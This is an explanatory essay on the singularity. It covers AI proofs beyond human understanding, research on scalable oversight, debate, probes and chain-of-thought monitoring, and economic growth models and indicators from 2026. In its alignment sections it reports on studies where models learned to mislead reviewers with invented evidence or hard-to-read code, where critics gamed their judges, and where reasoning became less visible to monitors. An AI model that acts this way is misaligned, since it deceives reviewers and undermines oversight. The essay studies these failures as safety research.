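Vinge called the singularity a "point", but he expected it to loom larger over human affairs as it approached, with automation reaching higher and higher levels of work before anything dramatic happened. Events in 2026 fit a gradual change better than a sudden one. People could no longer follow some proofs, but they could still easily see what was wrong with an AI-designed evaluation.

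Where the horizon lies also depends on the person. In early November, four specialists could follow the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, but Aaronson himself could not. Almost everyone else would have been unable to follow a human proof either, so it made no difference to them that a machine had found this one.

People have always depended on things they cannot explain or check. Airline passengers cannot check the engines, and few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates. They rely on other people who understand each part, can answer questions about it and have something to lose by being wrong. AI can break this arrangement by producing results that no person can explain. On this view, each individual has a horizon, but humanity crosses one only when following up a question no longer leads to a person who can answer it.

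The history of the classification is a reason not to trust that chain too much. Experts vouched for every part of the human proof, and one of the key arguments was still wrong. Lean is the better guarantee of correctness, while human experts are more useful for noticing that someone has asked the wrong question or for applying an idea somewhere new.

People fall permanently behind if results keep arriving faster than experts can understand them. Suppose 30 teams each need a month to explain one proof. They would finish OpenAI's 372 results in a little over a year. But if a batch of that size arrived every month, the backlog would grow by 342 a month, and even if AI made every team ten times as fast, it would still grow by 72. This is the "weakly superhuman" problem, in which people could understand any given result but not all of them.

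Vinge's strong superhumanity would require results that no person could ever understand. Nothing in the mathematics of 2026 demonstrates this. A machine produced the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, but specialists broke it into four steps that built on human work. Unlike Vinge's dog, people can also write an argument down and check it line by line, even when they cannot hold all of it in their heads. However, the specialists chose a proof close to their own research, and people will naturally explain the easiest proofs first. The Unique Games proof, with its alien construction, is a better test of whether some ideas are beyond human reach, but mathematicians have had only two months to work on it.

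## Alignment priorities when people cannot follow the work

People who worry about the incomprehensibility horizon would track the share of AI work that a competent person can still check more closely than the speed of AI research. They would also track how often reviewers approve work that later turns out to be wrong. They may have years to react, because different fields reach the horizon at different times. Expert review is the human check most likely to fail first, and they could easily miss the failure, because a reviewer who no longer understands the work can go on approving it. Power would go to the AI systems that produce the work and the companies that own them, because others would have to take them on trust.

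### How approval and understanding come apart

Most language models learn partly from human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training rewards the first model for answers with high predicted ratings. This trains the model to do good work only as long as reviewers can recognise good work.

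In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when reviewers cannot follow a model's work. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs, and gave reviewers three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised the approval rate for programs by 14 percentage points, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. In one version of the reading task, reviewers accepted 65% of wrong answers after training, up from 41%.

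Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The question-answering models learned to invent evidence or quote it selectively. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that reviewers tended to run.

These models were far from superhuman and took no part in designing their successors, so people can approve work they don't understand even without a runaway loop in which models design better models. This problem doesn't require faster economic growth either, only that companies train models on the approval of people who can't fully judge the work. A model with a hidden aim could also take advantage of this by putting a security hole into code that its reviewer doesn't understand.

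### What slips through

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of flaws in work they understand and 30% in work they don't. Out of 100 flaws, they would miss 10 in the first case and 70 in the second. Suppose also that a formal check, such as a proof in Lean, covers half the claims and catches every flaw in that half. If the flaws are spread evenly, the check catches 50 and leaves the other 50 to the reviewers.

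| Reviewers | Flaws missed without the formal check | Flaws missed with the formal check |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the work | 10 | 5 |
| Do not understand the work | 70 | 35 |

The check halves the number of missed flaws in both rows, but understanding the work reduces it more. Reviewers who don't understand the work would need a check that covers about 86% of the claims to reduce the number of missed flaws to 10.

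A formal check covers only what people can state exactly, so real flaws are probably more common in the rest, for example in whether a statement means what its author intended. If 80 of the 100 flaws are in the half that the check doesn't cover, reviewers who don't understand the work miss 56.

Training a model can also lower the reviewers' catch rate. In the 2024 reading task, they caught 59% of wrong answers before the model's training and 35% afterwards. Alignment research can therefore help by raising the catch rate, extending checks to more claims, or stopping training from making flaws harder to see.

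### Debate and AI critique

In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. This is meant to make false claims easier to spot, because an equally capable opponent has a reason to attack them. Debate mainly restores the ability to check answers, though a good criticism also explains why an answer is wrong.

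People seem to benefit from reading debates between AIs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Human judges picked the true one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so individual judges ended only 7.6 percentage points above chance. They started below chance partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic.

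Judges did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong. This is a concern because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, most people use AI in much the same way, asking one model and deciding whether to accept its answer. The paper looks for conditions that would make such a conversation reliable, and bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. If those rates are at most 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one round of questioning at most 30% of the time, and five independent rounds at most about 0.2% of the time. The rounds are not independent, however, if the person misunderstands the subject in the same way each time.

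Debate is less dependable when the judge is a weaker AI model. In one of Carro and colleagues' comparisons, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could have been due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In the simpler version of debate it tests, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic agrees or objects. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where it cut the judge's approval of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without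 testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could check for both conditions with little effort before relying on AI critics. A single critique also gave most of the benefit, so long debates may not be worthwhile for judging finished work.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes another approach, in which models cooperate to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. Like debate, this fails if the decisive point is too hard for the judge. A model can show the judge that line 400 of a proof contradicts line 12, but if the models disagree about a construction the judge can't follow, she can't tell which of them is right.

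### Training a strong model on a weaker judge

Training is a harder test than judging finished work because the model adapts to its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They used the known correct answers only to measure progress. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions eventually fell. Approval had similarly risen without better work in the 2024 experiment.

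They then added a critic, played by the same model. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes were in favour, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability is probably more valuable than the extra two points, because on tasks without known answers nobody can tell when a model has peaked and training should stop.

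The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room for a subtle objection. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit its judge unless researchers restrict it.

Other work on weak supervision uses no critic and relies on the strong model already knowing the right answer, so a weak teacher's imperfect labels only have to bring this knowledge out. The automated research at Anthropic used this approach and got excellent results on small models but almost no gain on a production-scale one. If this approach worked, people could predict that a model would do well on tasks too hard for them to judge, but they still couldn't explain or check any particular answer. It fails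 if the model learns to copy its teacher's mistakes.

### Getting models to report what they know

A model may leave information it has out of its answer, such as the fact that a program it wrote will fail on unusual inputs. If models reliably reported such information, people could check a result, and often get an explanation, by asking the model.

Researchers can train a model to be honest on questions whose answers they know, but the model can get a perfect score on those questions either by saying what is true or by saying what a careful reviewer would conclude. The two rules give different answers only where reviewers are wrong, which is where people most need the model's help.

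One result from Kenton and colleagues is mildly encouraging. When they prompted the model to behave in a misaligned way, training still raised its accuracy, and the gain was larger with a critic. However, a prompt is probably easier to override than an aim a model acquired during training, and the researchers could measure the improvement only because they knew the answers.

### Looking inside the model

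Interpretability research studies a model's internal computations. One common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that learns from the numbers inside the network to recognise a property such as whether the model is about to write harmful code. Probes mainly restore people's ability to predict what a model will do, because they can raise an alarm before it acts. They don't explain much, since a probe can detect a property without showing how the network arrived at it. OpenAI already uses probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by AI reviewers and human responders, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

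In the 2024 experiment, Wen and colleagues tested a probing method that had been almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance on models that had learned to mislead reviewers through ordinary training. One possible reason is that a model represents a persuasive wrong answer in the same way as a correct one, particularly if it has no better answer.

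Those were small models, and two years is a long time in this field. But researchers still usually need labelled examples of a failure to train a probe that detects it, and they have none for a failure that nobody has noticed. A method that explained the whole computation would avoid this problem, but people would then have to understand the explanation.

### Reasoning that people can read

Reasoning models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. If this text is faithful to the computation that produces the answer, it can restore people's ability to predict what the model is about to do, see its reasons and check its steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by many researchers, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this a "fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

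In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning, which should make it harder for them to hide anything in that reasoning. By September, however, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's new model Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

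OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identified several reasons a model's written reasoning can become harder to monitor. It found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training, meaning they predict text better, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can also give models more control over what they write. These are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

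Companies may be able to slow this loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model's reasoning for being informative about its output. In information theory, information is measured by how much it reduces uncertainty. Suppose a monitor sees a fifty-fifty chance that an agent will delete a file, which is one bit of uncertainty. If reading the agent's reasoning lets the monitor predict the outcome with 95% confidence, the uncertainty falls to about 0.29 bits, so the reasoning supplied 0.71 bits. Reasoning that sounds sensible but leaves the monitor no more certain than before supplies no information.

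Bakker and Anwar's team tested a training method that rewards informative reasoning directly. They used it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, for example because researchers had trained it to be short or to fool a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. The method uses no monitor during training, so the model has no monitor to learn to fool.

A model's reasoning can be informative and still be of no use to people. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that the text may contain the relevant information in a form nobody understands, or state it clearly while the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion. It is also unknown how well the gains in monitorability would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring.

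### Rules that keep work checkable

Governments could require companies to keep their systems legible. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitoring, and under the European Union's code of practice, according to Constantin, companies report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office. But a company could truthfully report that its new model is much harder to monitor and release it anyway. A stronger rule would require the company to show, after every major design change, that monitors still catch a set share of deliberately planted misbehaviour. The test would have to measure whether the model's written reasoning helps predict what the model does. Otherwise, companies could comply with fluent text that has little to do with the model's answer.

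Outside evaluators would also need more access. In 2023, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems and require audits, as quoted in *Governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*. Evaluators who see only a model's finished answers are in the same position as the reviewers in the 2024 experiment. To do better, they would need access to the model's written reasoning and internal computations, and enough time to study them. They would also need AI critics from outside the company, to avoid shared blind spots.

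A third option is to limit how people use results that they can't check. An unexplained result may be safe to use if it can be tested in another way. Rentosertib, a lung disease drug designed with generative AI, is in a trial that should enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks, according to Sanders. The trial can show whether the drug works even if nobody can explain how the AI arrived at it. Other unexplained results may be acceptable because people can easily reverse them. The results to restrict are those that people can neither test nor easily reverse, such as an AI-designed change to a country's electricity grid that nobody can try out on a smaller scale.

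### Altman's limit on intelligence

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a more direct solution, a limit on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". In his December interview, Altman said governments should set the limit so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He expects people to get smarter, so he does not think the limit has to last forever.

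Under the proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure of progress, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a reasonable reading until someone proposes a specific limit and someone to enforce it.

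Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of what Altman wants to protect. Models with lower perplexity can do more unwritten reasoning, so requiring a minimum perplexity would help to preserve monitoring. But a company could meet that requirement and still make a model harder to monitor by changing the architecture or adding reinforcement learning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) suggests that all leading companies publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of tasks they can do without written reasoning. A limit based on monitoring tests would protect monitoring more directly, but it would be harder to standardise.

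It is also unclear which people the limit refers to, since four specialists could follow the Aaronson–Ambainis proof when almost nobody else could. A single limit for all fields would be unclear too, because AI may be far ahead of people in one field and behind them in another. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that it is getting harder to understand exactly how capable AI is as it overtakes people in more respects.

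Even a well-designed limit on superintelligence would leave much of the threat. The models that misled reviewers in 2024 would have been far below any such limit. Many copies of a permitted model could also produce more work than people have time to read. The limit makes most sense as protection against Vinge's "strongly superhuman" minds, whose work people could not understand even with unlimited time. All the experiments described here used tasks whose answers people already knew or could check, so there is no evidence that the methods would work on such minds.

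### The case against limiting intelligence

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that governments should restrict what AI systems can do and which secrets they can reach. A system of modest intelligence that controls critical infrastructure can cause great harm, while a brilliant one has very little effect if it can't act or communicate.

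Luuk supports this with a model in which AI makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. An AI system picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, and otherwise picks one at random. If *r* is the share of hypotheses that would lead to progress, the chance that a test is productive is

β + (1 − β)r

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a superintelligent system with β = 0.9 has a 0.91 chance of success and an ordinary one with β = 0.1 has a 0.19 chance. A test takes equally long for both, so the superintelligent system makes progress 4.8 times as fast. This ratio rises towards 9 as productive hypotheses become rarer, but cannot exceed it. Mandatory approval for important steps reduces the advantage further, from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold in one of Luuk's simulations, because the superintelligent system wastes so little time elsewhere that waiting for approval takes up most of its time.

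Luuk also sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to limit intelligence. If AI improves very fast, no operator can reduce a running system's intelligence in time. If it improves slowly enough for people to intervene, restrictions on control and knowledge also have time to work. A limit would also make AI less useful, and another developer might build the more intelligent system anyway.

The dilemma is weaker against OpenAI's proposal, which would require safeguards before a company passes a threshold and so wouldn't depend on slowing a system that is already running. Even if restrictions on control also work in the slow case, people might want both. A more basic limitation for this threat is that every test in Luuk's model gives a clear answer. The model estimates how long a superintelligent system might need to make discoveries, but doesn't cover what happens when people can't tell whether a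 discovery is real.

Some of Luuk's recommendations depend more than others on people understanding the AI system's work. Restricting the system's permissions reduces the harm it can do even if nobody understands its work. Requiring human approval helps much less if the approver doesn't understand the request. Two officials who each catch 30% of flaws would together catch only 51%, even if their mistakes were independent, compared with 90% for one reviewer who understands the work.

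### The cost of refusing unexplained results

Any rule that keeps AI within human understanding also rules out some useful work. Suppose AI produces 1,000 results that nobody can explain, of which 900 are sound and 100 are flawed. Reviewers who catch 30% of the flaws and never reject a sound result would approve all 900 sound results and 70 flawed ones. A ban on using unexplained results would block those 70 flawed results, but also the 900 sound ones. The ban would be worthwhile only if the average flawed result did more than about 13 times as much harm as the average sound one did good.

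If a perfect formal check covered half of the results, people could safely use 450 sound ones without understanding them. The other half would still contain 450 sound results and 35 undetected flaws, so the break-even point for using those results would stay at about 13. A wrong theorem that wastes a few months of a mathematician's time probably falls well below that point, but a mistake that shuts down a national electricity grid could be far above it.

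## The economic growth singularity: models, thresholds and data

People who define the singularity as ever faster growth in output don't have to decide whether a machine is intelligent or whether anyone understands its work, because they expect any sufficiently important change to show up in world output.

### Why output

Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* points out that greater-than-human intelligence is easy to make. For example, someone with pencil and paper can multiply ten-digit numbers, which is very hard to do unaided. Clever people and clever machines stand out because they get useful things done faster and more cheaply, so the growth rate of the world economy is a common measure for all of them, one that excludes improvements that barely affect the total.

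The main weakness of this measure is that it lags behind events. An AI system could gain control of a government without changing that year's economic output.

If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Increase over 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 2-fold |
| 4.3% | 16 years | 2.6-fold |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 66-fold |
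| 30% | 2.6 years | About 420-fold |
| 100% | 1 year | About 8 million-fold |

World output has lately grown by roughly 3% a year, so the usual threshold for "explosive growth", 30% a year, is about ten times that pace. The economist William Nordhaus used 20%. Both numbers are conventions, and no theory predicts that anything special happens at either.

### Has growth sped up in jumps or smoothly?

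Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the world has already been through at least two singularities. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides human history into three eras, each with a fairly steady growth rate. He measures growth in the first era by population, because people lived near subsistence and extra output mostly fed extra people.

| Era | Doubling time | Growth per year | Speed-up over the era before |
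|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | 0.0003% | |
| Farming | About 900 years | 0.08% | About 250-fold |
| Industry | About 15 years | 4.7% | About 60-fold |

Hanson expects the economy to double every week to every month if another jump of similar size occurs. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a longer range of three weeks to three months. But *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) estimates that industry's own doubling time is 6.3 years and that the world is still slowly moving towards it. Dividing 6.3 years by the same numbers gives nine to 38 days, which is close to his range.

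The next growth transition might come with little warning. Hanson calculates that if it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would start doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal fluctuations.

His growth modes fit the historical estimates with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for a single accelerating curve in which output reaches infinity in 2004. The closer fit is less impressive than it sounds, because a model with several modes has more numbers to adjust. The oldest data are also very weak. The population of two million years ago, about ten thousand, is inferred from genetics, and the economic historian Brad De Long estimated early output from population figures. There have also been only two jumps to extrapolate from. The Foresight Institute essay assumes that each jump is a quarter the size of the last, which fits the two jumps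 of 250 and 60 just as well but gives a doubling time of one year instead of a few weeks.

The economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration without separate eras. More people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and they have still more ideas. Looking back over a million years, he found that population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size, as Ord summarises the result. In symbols, if *L* is population, then

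dL/dt = c · L²

where *c* is a constant. Suppose population grows by 1% a year today. The next doubling takes 50 years, the one after that 25 and the next 12.5, and the curve reaches infinity after 100 years. This is the same kind of growth that the equation for AI capability produces when *r* is 2.

Kremer's loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people. Ideas have also become harder to find. David Roodman, who modelled the same history for Open Philanthropy, replies that earlier slowdowns ended with bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, and that nobody can be sure whether the current one will.

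Kurzweil expected the rate of progress to double every decade, without sudden jumps or ever becoming infinite. If output growth had followed this rule from 3% in 2005, it would be about 13% a year in 2026 and would pass 30% around 2038. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* quotes his prediction that the debts people worried about in 2005 "will seem like a molehill by 2040", and points out that more than half of that time has passed. Slow output growth doesn't refute Kurzweil's rule, which was about technology, but it does suggest that technological progress turns into wealth much less directly than he thought.

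Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes two readings of past growth, as continuous acceleration or as a series of new growth modes. World growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, which counts against continuous acceleration. In Hanson's growth-mode account, however, growth is steady in every era until the era ends, so this steadiness is weak evidence about whether a jump is coming.

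### How machines could close the loop again

Factories can make machines much faster than families can raise workers. If machines could do people's work, more output could again lead to more workers, who would produce both goods and ideas.

Economists often write output as

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and computers), *L* is labour, and α is about one third. With the same number of workers, doubling the capital raises output by only 26%, because there are soon more machines than people can use. If machines can do all the work, labour drops out and the equation becomes Y = A · K. Doubling the machines then doubles output.

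Suppose machines produce half their own value each year, people reinvest 40% of output, and 10% of machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1, or 10% a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 30%, and another doubling raises it to 70%. With fixed technology, growth is fast but its rate stays constant. The rate keeps rising only if people or machines keep improving the technology.

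Hanson gives reasons to expect such an economy to improve quickly. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and workers made of computers would get cheaper at the same rate. More use of computers would also speed up their development.

He compares human tasks to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea. For a long time the sea covers a little more shoreline each year, and people whose tasks are still on dry land often earn more because machines do related work. If many tasks are about equally hard for machines, they form a plateau, and a small further rise floods them all. On this view, a sudden jump could follow decades of gradual automation.

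Machines may not have to replace people perfectly for capital alone to sustain economic growth. The "elasticity of substitution" measures how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, the inputs mostly have to be used together, like a lorry and its driver, while above 1, more of one can largely make up for less of the other. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) explain that adding capital cannot by itself keep an economy growing if the elasticity is 1 or less, but can once it reaches some value above 1 that depends on the economy's other features.

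That value could change as AI improves. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), people and machines can start out as complements, but machines take over more tasks as data and capital accumulate. Higher output then generates more data and capital, and output becomes infinite in finite time. If only data or only capital accumulates, growth stays finite.

### The case for 30% a year

Tom Davidson made the best-known case for explosive growth in Coefficient Giving's 2021 report *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. Standard growth models usually predict explosive growth once AI lets capital replace labour very effectively. The history of accelerating growth also supports this prediction. Davidson also argues from ignorance that, because nobody fully understands why growth has sped up enormously over the long run, it would be overconfident to rule out another large speed-up.

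The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the models' results depend on small differences in α. If labour drops out but α is even slightly below 1, returns diminish and growth eventually falls back to an ordinary rate. If α is slightly above 1, output goes to infinity. An economist who assumes that α is 1 or more has therefore more or less assumed the result.

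The objection is right about the very long run, which may be a long way off. In the earlier example, the stock of machines initially grows by 30% a year. If α is 0.95, the stock is still growing by 18% a year after it has grown about a thousandfold. If α is 0.7, growth stops when there are about a hundred times as many machines as at the start. Both economies would grow enormously before diminishing returns stopped them, so growth over the next few decades depends on how far α is below 1, and nobody has measured that for an economy run by machines.

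Growiec and Prettner reach a similar number with a different method. They expect that once production no longer needs people, output growth will rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20 to 30% a year. The Foresight Institute essay also bases its estimate on how fast computers improve, but gets 70 to 100% because it counts different improvements. Growiec and Prettner assume that energy and other supplies keep up, but acknowledge that electricity grids, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation could prevent this.

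### The bottleneck calculation

The most serious objection to all these forecasts is that a few slow tasks may hold back everything else. Suppose a share *s* of all tasks becomes *a* times as productive while the rest stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, and output starting at 1, output becomes

1 / (s/a + 1 − s)

If 90% of tasks become ten times as productive, output rises by a factor of 1 / (0.09 + 0.1), or about 5.3. If they become infinitely productive, the first term falls to zero and output rises by a factor of 1 / 0.1, or 10.

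| Productivity of the automated tasks | Output if 90% are automated | Output if 99% are automated |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100-fold | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000-fold | 9.9 | 91 |
| Infinite | 10 | 100 |

Each doubling of productivity in the automated tasks raises output by less than the one before. The first doubling raises output by 82%, going from 10-fold to 20-fold adds 31%, and going from 100-fold to 200-fold adds 4%. This is a form of Baumol's cost disease. As machine-made products become almost free, people spend most of their money on whatever is still hard to produce. The slow tasks account for 10% of the value of output at the start, 53% after a tenfold improvement in the automated tasks, and 92% after a hundredfold improvement.

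However, the calculation assumes that the number of people in the slow tasks stays the same. If everyone whose work had been automated moved into the remaining tenth of tasks, those tasks would have ten times as many workers, and the ceiling with infinite productivity elsewhere would rise from 10 to 100. Not everyone can become a nurse or an electrician, so the real ceiling is probably somewhere in between. If tasks can replace one another more easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 or above, there is no ceiling.

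Output can also grow explosively for several years even if it has a ceiling. A one-off tenfold rise spread evenly over eight years means growth of 33% a year. Someone who looked only at the 30% threshold would call this a growth singularity, even though growth would stop once output reached the ceiling.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the bottleneck argument to AI in 2017. They accepted that AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas and cause a growth singularity, but found that the sectors hardest to improve would limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which surveys this literature, reports that Charles Jones has since applied the argument to research itself, where a few steps that are hard to improve can hold up the rest. In a 2026 model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI automates the production of both goods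 and ideas, but human labour improves slowly and still limits growth.

Davidson and his co-authors disagree in a 2026 paper, finding that a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. This is possible because the ceiling in the bottleneck formula, 1 / (1 − s), doubles each time the share of unautomated tasks, 1 − s, halves. For the ceiling to rise by 30% a year, that share has to shrink by about 23% a year. If it started at 10% of all tasks, it would fall to 0.7% after ten years.

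These models therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In 2025, Jones and Tonetti themselves found that a singularity occurs if capital benefits enough from new ideas. The dispute is mainly about how quickly AI can take over the hardest remaining tasks, which mathematics cannot settle. People may keep doing some tasks for reasons unrelated to AI's ability, for example because the law requires a human judge or patients want a human nurse.

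### What forecasters and investors expect

Growiec and Prettner collect forecasts of when AI will do every economically valuable task better than people. These include 2027 from two well-known scenarios, 2032 as the median on the forecasting site Metaculus in April 2026, and 2047 from a survey of AI researchers published in 2024. Many of the survey's respondents would probably give an earlier date now. The forecasts are only for the technology, and economists who expect bottlenecks think explosive growth might not follow for a long time, if ever.

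Investment in AI also implies a forecast of its economic effects. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology companies made $380 billion in capital investments in 2025 and were likely to spend about twice as much in 2026. They argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. To justify the investment projected through 2027, a boom would have to raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. If that sector made up, say, 5% of the economy, this would produce a one-time increase in total output of about 8.5%. Investors can therefore be very optimistic about AI without expecting a singularity.

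Interest rates are another indirect forecast. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save, so belief in explosive growth should push interest rates up. As of July 2026, inflation-adjusted ten-year US rates were somewhat high but still within their historical range, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

### Nordhaus's tests

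Nordhaus asked what the statistics would look like if an economic singularity were approaching. In one of his simulations, described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Capital slowly takes a larger share of income and growth accelerates, even though the pace of innovation stays the same.

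From this reasoning Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity:

- capital can easily replace labour
- productivity growth is rising
- capital receives a rising share of income
- capital is growing faster than output
- information technology is a rising share of capital
- official statistics are missing a growing amount of productivity growth

Only the tests for rising shares of capital and information technology passed, and both shares were rising so slowly that they would need about a century to reach the necessary level. The other four results were negative or ambiguous. He concluded in his 2021 paper that the singularity was not near, which *Are we approaching the singularity?* takes to mean not before 2100. But extrapolating slow trends for a century is a poor way to detect a sudden break, and his data predates modern AI.

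The Stanford lab now updates the exercise every month. It kept three of the tests and dropped three, two of them because they are hard to measure. It dropped the other, the ratio of capital to output, because it expects that ratio to fall if machines become very productive. Nordhaus had expected the ratio to rise, so one of his negative results may not have been evidence against a singularity.

The lab tracks twelve indicators, including some it added itself. It simulates how each would probably have varied if it had stayed around its 2010 level, then checks how unusual the recent figures are. A figure above 95% of the simulated ones counts as strong evidence, and one above 80% to 95% of them counts as mild evidence. The results on 1 July 2026 were as follows.

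| Evidence for explosive growth | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing's share of equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; two measures of productivity growth; energy use; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |

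The indicators gave two strong results and four mild ones. If nothing unusual were happening and the indicators were independent, chance would produce about 0.6 strong results and 1.8 mild ones on average. But several indicators measure nearly the same thing, so they are not independent. Both strong results also continue trends that began long before modern AI, and the lab's method is designed to count an old trend as evidence if it continues.

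The supply-chain measures come closest to tracking the loop in which machines make machines. They measure the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to the owners of capital across its whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making the product and all its inputs without any human work. For electronics, the share was flat or slightly falling. Philip Trammell, an economist at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, commented in the lab's June edition that there was "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation in the macroeconomic data".

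### The American economy in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by about 1.1% in those three months. The rate had been 2.2% in the second quarter and 0.2% at the end of 2025. The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%, and the government will publish another estimate on 23 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%*).

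Output per hour worked is a better guide to whether AI is making work more productive. It rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. At that rate, it would double in 33 years. The bureau first estimated the quarter's annualized growth at 3.6% (Times of Oman, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026), then raised the estimate to 4.9% on 8 December (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026*, 2026). If the figures for earlier quarters don't change, growth over the year becomes about 2.4%. Manufacturing productivity fell at an annual rate of 0.5%.

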